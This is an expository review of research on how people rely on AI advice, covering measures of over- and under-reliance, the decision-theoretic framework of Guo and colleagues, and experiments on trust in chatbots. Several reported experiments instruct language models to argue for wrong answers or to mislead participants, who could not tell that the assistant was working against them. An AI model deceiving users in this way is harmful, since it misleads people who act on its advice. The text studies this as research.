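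Two simpler measures describe how often people change their answers and whether the changes are for better or worse. Dominance strength is the number of changed answers divided by the number of recommendations, or 25/100 for the nurse. Dominance orientation is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by the total number of changes. Hers is (15 − 10)/25, or 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1.

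In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) prefer the odds ratios to Schemmer and colleagues' percentages, partly because they expect that including every decision in *N* makes the estimates more precise. The gain is probably small, because the nurse's automation bias would still depend on how she responded to the same 18 pieces of wrong advice. If she judged 900 more patients and she and the AI agreed about all of them, it would only move from 1.28 to 1.25. The ratios are also easy to misread. Campagner and colleagues themselves write that automation bias equals 1 when relative self-reliance is zero, but by their formula it equals 1 when relative self-reliance is 50 percent.

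They applied these measures to about 15,000 decisions from four medical studies. They report 330 clinicians in total, but the samples they describe add up to 314. The largest study, with 274 participants, used endoscopy video clips. The others used heart tracings, knee MRI scans and spine X-rays.

The MRI and X-ray studies show that clinicians can agree with an AI at similar rates but respond very differently to its advice. Their final answers matched the AI's 71 percent of the time in the MRI study and 72 percent in the X-ray study. But the radiologists who read the MRI scans changed only 6 percent of their answers after seeing the advice, compared with 24 percent for the orthopedists who read the X-rays. The radiologists' self-anchoring bias was 6.94, meaning that they kept far more mistakes than they corrected, while the orthopedists' was 0.20. The X-ray results are much less certain because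 they come from only 84 decisions, with seven people judging 12 images each.

Campagner and colleagues suggest making the radiologists more aware of what the AI can do, but this might not help much. The radiologists were right 79 percent of the time on their own and the AI 80 percent, so following its advice more often, whether or not it was right, would barely improve their accuracy. To improve more, they would have to accept more of its right advice without accepting much more of its wrong advice, and their automation bias of 0.02 may be low only because they ignored nearly all advice.

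### When the AI confirms a mistake

The relative measures leave out every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because, when the person then keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They regard it as collaboration rather than reliance when the shared answer is wrong and the person then finds the right one.

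Leaving out the agreements makes sense for measuring how often advice changes people's minds, but it hides a serious kind of error, in which the AI reassures someone who is already wrong. The nurse and the AI both got six patients wrong. Without the AI's matching answers, she might have felt unsure about some of them and asked a doctor. The man with the sore calf may be another example, if he already suspected a strain and the chatbot's answer stopped him from calling a clinic. The traditional view counts all six of the nurse's errors as over-reliance, which may be unfair because she might have made them without the advice.

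People can also give up a right answer after the AI has agreed with it. In the X-ray study, the less confident orthopedists changed slightly more answers for the worse than for the better, and Campagner and colleagues attribute this mostly to mistakes of this kind. Neither relative AI reliance nor relative self-reliance counts them.

Campagner and colleagues use confidence ratings to learn something from cases in which the clinician and the AI agree. If both are right, they count the case as appropriate reliance only if the clinician becomes more confident. If both are wrong and the clinician keeps the answer, they count it only if the clinician becomes less confident. They then add the cases in which the clinician resisted wrong advice or corrected a mistake, and divide by the total.

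This includes the confirmed mistakes again, but the score can depend more on confidence than on decisions. The nurse has 23 appropriate cases among her disagreements with the AI. Her score is 23 percent if her confidence never changes when the AI agrees with her, and 83 percent if it changes in the desired direction every time, even though her 100 final answers are the same. An expert who is already certain and correct would score badly because she cannot become more confident. This may partly explain why the MRI radiologists scored 28 percent, compared with 51 percent across all four studies.

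It might be better to record what people do next. Researchers could let the nurse order a scan or ask a colleague, and see whether she does so less often after the AI agrees with her. This would show whether the AI's agreement reassures her, and whether it reassures her as much when she and the AI are both wrong.

The eight outcomes also become less informative when a question has more than two possible answers. A nurse who wrongly suspects a strained muscle might switch to the AI's wrong diagnosis of arthritis. Both her answers would be wrong, so she would fall under the same outcome as if she had ignored the advice.

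### Whether answering first changes the result

Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked people to answer in at least two steps, and four showed some participants the advice from the beginning. Guo and colleagues see an advantage in having people predict first, because it ensures that they consider their own view as well as the AI's. But few people write down a diagnosis before asking a chatbot about a sore calf.

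Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first changes the task, because people have already thought about the question when the advice arrives and may be reluctant to abandon the answer they just gave. They cite research suggesting that answering first can reduce over-reliance, and think it may help explain why their participants accepted so little right advice. A judge-advisor experiment could therefore make a chatbot look safer than it would be at home, where people may read its answer before forming their own.

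Researchers could estimate this effect by randomly assigning people to answer without advice, with advice from the start, or both before and after advice. Suppose that, among patients the AI misjudges, nurses are wrong about 25 percent when they work alone, 67 percent after answering twice, and 80 percent when they see the advice immediately. The advice would mislead nurses about an additional 42 percent of these patients under the judge-advisor design, and 55 percent in more ordinary use. As in the three-step test, comparing separate groups gives only averages. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating what a particular person would have answered alone from the answers of people who worked without advice, but they admit this too would be only an approximation.

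The best order may also vary with the task. Cabitza and Campagner compared several ways for clinicians to work with AI on MRI scans, X-rays, endoscopies and heart tracings, and none gave the most accurate results for all four. An experiment that uses a different order from the one clinicians will use at work may therefore give misleading results about their reliance and accuracy.

### How often the AI is wrong

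Researchers choose how much wrong advice participants see. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86 percent accurate, but they selected reviews for the experiment so that it was right on only half of them. Otherwise, each participant would have seen about two pieces of wrong advice in 16 reviews, too few to measure how people respond to it.

The choice has a large effect on some of the results. In the original example, the nurse's final answer is right for 69 of the 76 patients the AI gets right, and 8 of the 24 it gets wrong. If she responds to each kind of advice as before but the AI is right only half the time, her relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and over-reliance stay the same, but her final accuracy falls from 77 to about 62 percent. She would be right about 73 percent of the time on her own, so using the AI now lowers her accuracy, whereas it raised it in the original example.

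Schemmer and colleagues' condition for appropriate reliance is especially sensitive to this. If the nurse's habits stay the same, she does better with the AI's advice than either she or the AI would alone only when the AI's accuracy is between about 68 and 78 percent. Below that range she would do better working alone, and above it, always copying the AI. Whether her reliance counts as appropriate therefore depends on the test set as well as on her habits.

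Researchers can correct for an unusual test set by measuring how people respond to right and wrong advice separately and weighting the results by how often the AI is right in real use. If the AI is right 86 percent of the time, the nurse's expected accuracy would be about 83 percent. The correction assumes that people do not become warier after seeing many mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues made such wariness less likely by giving no feedback after two practice reviews, but people who can recognize some mistakes unaided may still notice how common they are. The researchers' choice of mistakes also affects the results, because an absurd answer is easier to reject than a plausible one.

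These rates are also imprecise when they come from few cases. The nurse's relative self-reliance of 44 percent comes from only 18 patients, so her long-run rate could plausibly be between about 25 and 66 percent. In the hotel review experiment, each person saw eight pieces of wrong advice and was initially right in roughly half the cases, so one different answer would change that person's relative self-reliance by about 25 points. Such data can be used to compare large groups but not to judge one user.

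Relative AI reliance can mislead when used to compare groups with different skills, even with plenty of data, because it includes only the questions that a person first got wrong. A trainee may get easy questions wrong where the AI's answer makes the mistake obvious, while an expert's few mistakes may all be on hard questions where nobody can easily tell who is right. The trainee could then score higher without being any better at judging advice. Giving everyone the same questions doesn't solve this, because which questions count still depends on each person's first answers. Researchers would need to compare the groups on questions that both first got wrong.

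When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often can improve an overall reliance score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice given either as one combined recommendation or in separate parts. Explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the combined advice and by 3.8 points with the separate parts. But they did not have a measurably different effect on how often people followed right and wrong advice, so the researchers warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

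## Separating how much users rely from when they rely

Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot about 100 customers with sore calves. The chatbot is right about 95 of them, and the pharmacist alone would have been right about 60, so the pharmacist follows it every time. If nothing about the five wrong answers suggested that they were wrong, it was reasonable to follow them too, although the traditional view counts those five cases as over-reliance.

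*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance, because whether a choice counts as appropriate depends on how the case turned out. The paper gives the example of two identical loan applications that an AI recommends approving. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By this definition, a loan officer who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although the officer could not have told the applications apart.

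Fok and Weld would rather judge the user's strategy. Reliance is then appropriate if people follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would, and reject its advice otherwise. That expectation depends on what they know. Someone who knows only that the AI is usually better should always follow it, and so can never do better than it does. To do better, they need to know something about when it fails. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it is often wrong there.

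Researchers need a standard for justified reliance that depends neither on luck nor on the user's own mistaken beliefs. If users' own expectations set the standard, a patient who wrongly believes that a chatbot is nearly perfect could defend following any of its advice.

### Too much and too little at once

Guo and colleagues propose such a standard in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They begin with a contradiction in earlier research. In many experiments, people helped by an AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. But most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they relied on it too much.

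The same person can follow an AI too little overall and still accept too much of its wrong advice. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Someone rejects 6 of its right answers, accepts 8 of its 10 wrong ones, and corrects the other 2. They score 86, when copying the AI every time would have scored 90. Yet 8 of their 14 errors came from accepting wrong advice. A researcher who looked at the score would encourage them to follow the AI more, while one who looked at the errors would warn them against it.

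Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases. If the person in this example can't tell good advice from bad, they should follow all of it and accept the 10 errors; otherwise, they should reject the advice they judge to be bad and follow the rest.

### The framework step by step

The framework treats the final decision as a choice between the person's own first answer and the AI's answer. It compares the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and knows how often each is right in similar cases. The rational decision-maker doesn't know the correct answer, so they can still choose the wrong one.

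In the earlier example, the nurse and the AI agreed about 60 patients and were right about 54 of them. They disagreed about the other 40. Suppose that only 20 of these 40 had a recent blood test in their records, and that the AI is much more accurate when it has a test result.

| Disagreements | Patients | AI right | Nurse right at first | Nurse follows AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test in the record | 20 | 16 | 4 | 15 |
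| No blood test | 20 | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 18 | 25 |

The **reliance level** is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer:

*γ* = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ first answer).

The nurse's reliance level is 25/40, or 62.5 percent.

The **rational baseline** is the best score possible without looking at individual cases, by always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer. If *S* is the payoff and E is the average, then

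*R*₀ = max(E[*S*(AI's answer)], E[*S*(own answer)]).

With one point for each correct answer, the AI alone scores 76 and the nurse alone 72, so the baseline is 76.

The **rational benchmark** is the average score of someone who chooses the better option in each case, given everything visible about it, which the formula calls *v*:

*R* = E[max(E[*S*(AI's answer) | *v*], E[*S*(own answer) | *v*])].

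The rational decision-maker would follow the AI about all 20 patients with a blood test and reject its advice about the 20 without one, scoring 54 + 16 + 14 = 84. This means following the AI in half of the disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 50 percent. The nurse's level is 62.5 percent, so she over-relies in the decision-theoretic sense, meaning she follows the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would.

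The **value of rational complementation** is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case:

Δ = *R* − *R*₀ = 84 − 76 = 8.

The **mis-reliant rational benchmark**, *R*ₘ, is the best score possible for someone who has to follow the AI as often as the nurse does. To get it, they would follow the AI for all 20 patients with a blood test and 5 of those without. On average, the AI would be right for 1.5 of those 5, and the nurse's own answers would be right for 10.5 of the remaining 15. The score is 54 + 16 + 1.5 + 10.5 = 82.

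The nurse's actual score, *B*, is 77. Her losses are

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ)/Δ = (84 − 82)/8 = 0.25

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*)/Δ = (82 − 77)/8 = 0.625.

She therefore loses a quarter of the possible gain because she follows the AI at the wrong overall rate, and five eighths because she follows it on the wrong patients. The remaining eighth is the one point by which she beats the AI.

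She would not necessarily recover the quarter by following the AI less often. If she followed it for only 20 patients and chose them no better than before, so that 12 had a blood test and 8 did not, her score would fall from 77 to 76. The reliance loss is how much the wrong rate would lower the score of someone with perfect discrimination, which she doesn't have. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice an attempt to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

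The nurse has some idea when the AI is right. If she had followed it in 25 of the disagreements chosen at random, she would have scored 74.5 on average, which is lower than her actual score. Her discrimination loss of 0.625 means that she still falls well short of the best possible choice.

Payoffs also let some mistakes count more than others. Suppose a missed clot is ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan. The nurse suspects a clot, the AI disagrees, and in cases like this the AI is right 80 percent of the time. Following the AI has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, while ordering a scan has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. She should order the scan, although the AI is probably right. Under the traditional view, she would be under-relying on the AI in the 80 percent of cases where it is right.

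### Doing better together

Schemmer and colleagues' condition for appropriate reliance is that a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. This is usually called complementary performance, and in the framework it means that *B* is higher than *R*₀. The nurse's *B* is one point higher than *R*₀ and could rise by another seven points.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

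In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) define appropriate reliance as accepting more right advice than one rejects and rejecting more wrong advice than one accepts. They prove that people can achieve complementary performance without it. The nurse is an example, because she accepts most of the wrong advice that contradicts her.

They then examined seven sets of decisions by clinicians and found complementary performance in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right than kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts suggest a different problem, that the clinicians followed the AI too rarely. In those four sets, they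 followed it in only 13 to 32 percent of disagreements, although it was right in 56 to 68 percent of them.

### Three older experiments

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three experiments from 2019 to 2021, before people commonly used chatbots. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, and gave them advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People with the AI's advice scored higher than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve scores overall, because the explanations raised scores when the AI was right and lowered them when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much.

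The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would have. But this lowered their performance very little, since the mis-reliant benchmark was close to the rational benchmark with every type of explanation. Someone who has to follow the AI a few times too often, but chooses well, will do so on questions where it is nearly as likely to be right as they are. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

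Researchers still sometimes infer over-reliance from a pattern like the one Bansal and colleagues saw. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which showing people an AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers took the difference as a sign of over-reliance. People did often adopt wrong answers, but help that raises accuracy on some questions without lowering it on others is worth having. To determine whether people followed the AI too often, we would need to know what a rational user could have achieved with the same information.

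The second reanalysis concerned an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was far better at this than the participants. Even a rational decision-maker who saw both answers could barely improve on the AI's, so the experiment was a poor test of complementary performance. When there is so little to gain, dividing losses by Δ, the most anyone could gain, also makes small losses look large. A one-point loss would appear as 2.0 if Δ were half a point, but as 0.125 if Δ were eight points.

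In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and others saw it immediately. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their overall rate of following the AI closer to the right level without helping them recognize which predictions to follow.

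These results don't show that discrimination is always the bigger problem. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten data sets, including skin cancer diagnoses, deepfake videos and the reviews from Lai and Tan's experiment. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time if it was right and about 20 percent of the time if it was wrong.

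Berger and colleagues borrowed two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. If *H* is the share of right advice that people follow and *F* the share of wrong advice, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2,

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, with 50 percent at zero. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination. A positive *c* means a tendency to reject advice, and a negative *c* a tendency to accept it.

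The average rates in the ten data sets give a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. The nurse's rates when she disagreed with the AI, 68 and 56 percent, give a *d*′ of 0.33 and a *c* of −0.31. She is about as bad as the people in these studies at telling right advice from wrong, but she accepts advice readily, while most of them resisted it. For the hotel reviews, where the AI was 87 percent accurate and unaided people only 51 percent, Berger and colleagues conclude that people could have done much better just by taking more advice.

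### Choosing a remedy

Telling people how accurate an AI is may help if they follow it too often or too rarely overall, but if they follow it in the wrong cases, they need to know when it is likely to be right. Telling the nurse that the AI is 76 percent accurate would be of little use, because she is almost as accurate herself. Her score could rise from 77 to 84 if she were told that, when she and the AI disagree, it is right for 80 percent of patients with a blood test and 30 percent of those without.

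The distinction isn't always this neat. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people who learned the AI's overall accuracy had a lower discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of the words that influenced its verdict, while their reliance losses were similar. This is surprising because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which reviews the AI judged correctly. Perhaps people who knew how good the AI was overruled it only when they felt especially sure.

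Another approach is to choose an AI whose mistakes are easier to recognize. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows that people may do better with a less accurate AI if its confidence is a better guide to when it is right. Suppose the nurse could switch to an AI that is right in only 20 of the 40 disagreements, instead of 22. It marks 20 answers as confident, and 19 of those are right. It marks the other 20 as unsure, and 1 of those is right. By following only the confident answers, she could score 54 + 19 + 19 = 92, compared with a maximum of 84 with the more accurate AI. She would gain nothing if she ignored the markings.

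Fok and Weld argue that only explanations that make an AI's answer easy to check can help a person and the AI do better together than either would alone. If an AI highlights a path through a maze, a person can confirm that it leads out by following it, which is much faster than finding a path themselves. But if an AI highlights the words that made it call a review fake, a person still can't verify from those words that the review is fake.

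Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. They simulated this using the recorded decisions, and it was more accurate in all ten data sets than giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But it needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. It also did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time.

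### What the rational decision-maker knows

All these calculations depend on the benchmark, which is easy to set too high. The nurse's patients fall into two groups, but real cases may each be unique. If researchers treated every patient as a separate kind of case, their rational decision-maker would know from the data who was right about each one and would resolve all 40 disagreements correctly. The benchmark would rise from 84 to 94. The nurse's reliance loss would fall to 0.17 and her discrimination loss would rise to 0.78, even though her decisions had not changed.

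Statisticians call this overfitting, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their main results use a benchmark of this kind as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they sorted similar cases into groups and checked that the results held for cases they had not used to form the groups. Their conclusions stayed the same, including the small reliance loss in the LSAT experiment. Groups can also be too broad. If researchers ignored the blood tests and grouped all 40 disagreements together, the benchmark would be 76, and the nurse would appear to beat a perfectly rational decision-maker only because she used information that the researchers left out.

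Even a realistic benchmark may be unfair to the user. The rational decision-maker knows that the AI is right about only 6 of the 20 disputed patients without a blood test, but the nurse may not have been told this. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if they had enough information to work out the best choice. Of the 46 studies of AI advice they reviewed, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment.

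Hullman and colleagues also divide the loss into smaller parts, which would help explain the nurse's results. She may start with the wrong idea of how good the AI is. She may not notice that a blood test is missing, or may notice but not change her mind enough. Or she may realize that the AI is probably wrong and follow it anyway because she is tired. Better information would help with a wrong starting belief, while rest would help if she is too tired to act on what she knows.

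Sometimes nobody has the information that the rational decision-maker needs. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a rational user who doesn't know exactly how good the AI is and wants to be sure that using it won't make their predictions worse. If the AI's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from the user's, or are unrelated to them, and its predictions contain at least some signal, the user can always gain by giving them a little weight. If both tend to make the same errors, a guaranteed gain is possible only when

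largest shared error < smallest signal × noise share.

The shared error is the covariance between the user's errors and the AI's, or how much they vary together. The signal is the covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, and the noise share is the fraction of the variance in the user's predictions that comes from error. For example, if the signal could be as low as 0.4 and the noise share is 0.5, the shared error has to be below 0.2.

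Byun and Wilder compared people's predictions with those of language models on forecasting and social science questions, and found that the people's errors were positively correlated with the models'. Asking the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. Users who insist on a guarantee against loss may therefore be right to ignore useful advice. But that standard is cautious, and someone willing to risk a small loss for a likely gain could still use the AI.

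Shared evidence can also mislead people who don't realize it is shared. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that advice never hurts a perfectly rational user on average, but can hurt one who wrongly treats it as independent. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a clot, and a blood test raises it to 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1. If the AI agrees only because it read the same test, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 75 percent. If she counts its opinion as separate evidence of the same strength, the odds become 9 to 1 and she will be 90 percent sure. The reliance level doesn't capture this mistake because it is calculated only from cases in which she and the AI disagree.

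### When there is no first answer

The framework also requires knowing what the person would have answered alone. For the LSAT questions, Guo and colleagues modeled this as a random draw from the answers people tend to give to each question. First answers are therefore simulated the same way for strong and weak students, and a strong student might appear to have followed good advice on questions they could have answered anyway.

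People may also reach an answer that neither they nor the AI began with. A man who thinks he has strained his calf might hear from a chatbot that he should go to the emergency room, and decide to call his doctor instead. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) counts such results as possible cases of complementary performance, but the original framework allows only a choice between the two starting answers. With numerical predictions, the final answer often lies between the two.

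The 2025 paper by Guo and colleagues removes this restriction by asking how much a piece of information could add to what people's decisions already reflect. If *D* stands for their decisions and *V* for the new information, its value is

*R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*),

where *R* is the best average payoff that a rational decision-maker could achieve with what is in the brackets. The value is zero if people have already made full use of the information or if it is irrelevant.

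The researchers tested this with 421 people who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Two AIs were about equally accurate, but one used two features of the houses that the researchers had disguised from participants with meaningless labels. This AI provided more information that people lacked, and it reduced their errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other. When the researchers highlighted the features that gave the AI information people lacked, the difference grew, with reductions of 6.9 and 5.3 points respectively. These improvements are small, and the researchers designed the experiment to produce them, but they suggest that an explanation can help by pointing out what the user doesn't already know.

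The same method can measure how much of an AI's information people leave unused. In data from an earlier experiment on deepfake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the information value available for deciding whether a video was fake, while people's unaided judgments contained about 15 percent. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgments contained only about 30 percent.

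## Whether trust follows accuracy or presentation

Suppose two chatbots tell the man with the sore calf that he has strained a muscle, one in a flat sentence and the other in a warm, confident paragraph. If he would believe only the second, the presentation persuaded him, since the advice is the same. The three-step test varies an assistant's accuracy, and a second test can hold accuracy fixed and vary only the presentation. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 ran one of these tests with language models, and one ran both. Most measured reliance, and some also measured self-reported trust.

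### Assistants that are always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. The questions were hard, and in the first two experiments participants got about half right, which is no better than guessing.

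Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, in chats of about six messages. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Some participants received feedback after each conversation, which was the right answer to the question.

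The last three columns of the table show how many people adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation, grouped by the model's record in the first four.

| Experiment | People | Feedback | Initial confidence | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 95% | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
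| 3 | 97 students | No | 95% | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

When people got feedback, they followed an assistant with a good record much more often than one with a bad record, but without feedback the record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, the always-wrong assistant even persuaded more people than the always-right one, 48 percent compared with 38, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

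The rates are much lower in Experiment 3 because students were more confident in their initial answers. In the first two experiments, the researchers chose a final question the student had been very unsure about. In the third, they chose the one the student had been most confidently right about, so the assistant had to talk students out of a correct answer. Also, 217 of the 420 students in Experiment 3 saw a bare answer from the assistant instead of having a conversation with it.

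Well-founded trust can still lead to mistakes. In Experiment 3, students who had just seen the assistant answer four out of four questions correctly were then given a wrong answer, and 67 percent of them gave up a right answer because of it. This would count as over-reliance if only outcomes were measured, even though the students had good evidence for trusting the assistant and no warning that it was about to change.

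Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation and mostly lowered their reliance when feedback exposed its mistakes. Because reliance started high, a good record could raise it only a little. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and to trust the assistant more as it proved reliable.

### A fault in users or a lack of evidence

If people's trust does not fall when a system's accuracy does, they may simply have had no way to notice its mistakes. Jones and colleagues could test this in Experiment 3 because they assigned feedback at random. People responded to the assistant's record when they could see it, so the main problem without feedback seems to have been a lack of evidence about its accuracy.

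Students who received no feedback had very little evidence of how accurate their assistant was. In the first four conversations, every assistant agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, whatever its accuracy. The always-right assistant agreed when the student was right, and the always-wrong one agreed when the student was wrong. Students could not tell which was happening from how sure they felt, because the researchers had picked questions that students felt sure about whether they were right or wrong. Across the experiments, 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

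Students did sometimes recognize a false argument. In Experiment 3, the assistant persuaded students who received no feedback in 81 percent of disagreements when it defended the right answer and 48 percent when it defended the wrong one. Jones and colleagues find it worrying that students did not become more skeptical of the assistant after resisting its false claims.

But to a student who kept both answers that the assistant agreed with, the always-wrong assistant would have seemed right about three times out of four, because students sided with it in about one of the two disagreements. The always-right assistant would have seemed right about 3.6 times out of four, because students sided with it in about 1.6 of the two. That is a small difference to learn from, and fewer than 100 students were in this part of the experiment.

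The students in Experiment 1 are harder to excuse, because they knew that the assistant had been wrong four times in a row. When a question has two possible answers, an assistant that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because users can choose the other answer. Yet 61 percent of these students adopted its fifth answer, compared with the roughly 40 percent that random switching would have produced.

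Even following the assistant after four wrong answers might be reasonable for a student who has used chatbots a lot. On the researchers' scale, zero confidence means a pure guess, so a student with 21 percent confidence had about a 60 percent chance of being right. Suppose the student's past experience of chatbots is equivalent to having seen ten answers, nine of them right. Four wrong answers make that 9 out of 14, or 64 percent, so the assistant still looks slightly more reliable than the student's own guess. A student without that experience would not have this reason to follow it. To tell the two kinds of student apart, researchers would have to ask people before the first conversation how often they expected the assistant to be right.

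The students' opinions of the assistant matched its accuracy more closely than their behavior did. In Experiment 1, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7 when it was always wrong and 4.1 when it was always right. In Experiment 2, where they received no feedback, they still noticed that the always-right assistant made fewer mistakes, but they followed it no more often than the others.

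However, participants could not tell why the assistant was wrong. In Experiment 1, someone had instructed the always-wrong assistant to mislead them, but they thought it was about equally likely to have made honest errors. Feedback about accuracy can therefore correct people's trust in an assistant's competence without helping them judge whether the assistant is working against them.

These results come from five short conversations in a single session, and the researchers paid nothing extra for right answers. The experiments without feedback included only undergraduates at one American university. A patient who uses a chatbot for months may learn more about it, particularly if the patient already knows the answers to some of the questions. But people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and a patient may never find out whether the advice was right.

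### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, the adviser was either a language model or another participant, and everyone who received advice also received feedback. People ended up with the model's answer 83 percent of the time and the human adviser's answer 65 percent of the time. These figures include conversations in which the person and the adviser agreed from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the model persuaded 83 percent of people and the human advisers persuaded 50 percent.

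A good record also helped the model more than it helped human advisers. In the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 90 percent of people if it had always been right and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. The rates for human advisers were 51 and 45 percent, not a significant difference.

The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them, and about half the time it differed from the answer they had first given. Their messages were only about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when they defended a right answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the model. The comparison therefore does not show that people trust machines more than they trust other people, since a doctor answering a medical question would presumably do better than these participants did.

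Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Those with a human adviser did no better than chance at guessing which it was, and they followed the advice about equally often whichever they guessed. The model's advantage therefore seems to have come from its arguments and writing rather than from people's faith in AI.

### Right and wrong answers from the same assistant

Unlike the students, a patient who uses a single chatbot needs to know more than its overall record, because it may be right about most things and wrong about the calf. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested whether people can tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents,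 but it costs 5.

Their first experiment had 359 participants, 238 of whom could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, each with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent if it was wrong.

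The chatbot misled people less often than the second figure, 79.8 percent, might suggest, because participants did not record an answer before consulting it and many would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. The 121 people without a chatbot got 45.8 percent of the questions right. Those with one got 71.0 percent right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 percent right when it was set to give wrong ones, counting questions on which they never consulted it.

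Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out their own. They add that surrender is not always irrational, and their results support this. People with a chatbot that was wrong half the time would score about 51 percent on average, five points more than those without it. If they used it in the same way whatever its accuracy, they would benefit as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time.

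People using the chatbot could have done much better by rejecting more of its wrong answers, so most of their loss was discrimination loss. The chatbot also made people more confident, at 77 percent on average compared with 65 percent without it. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than others.

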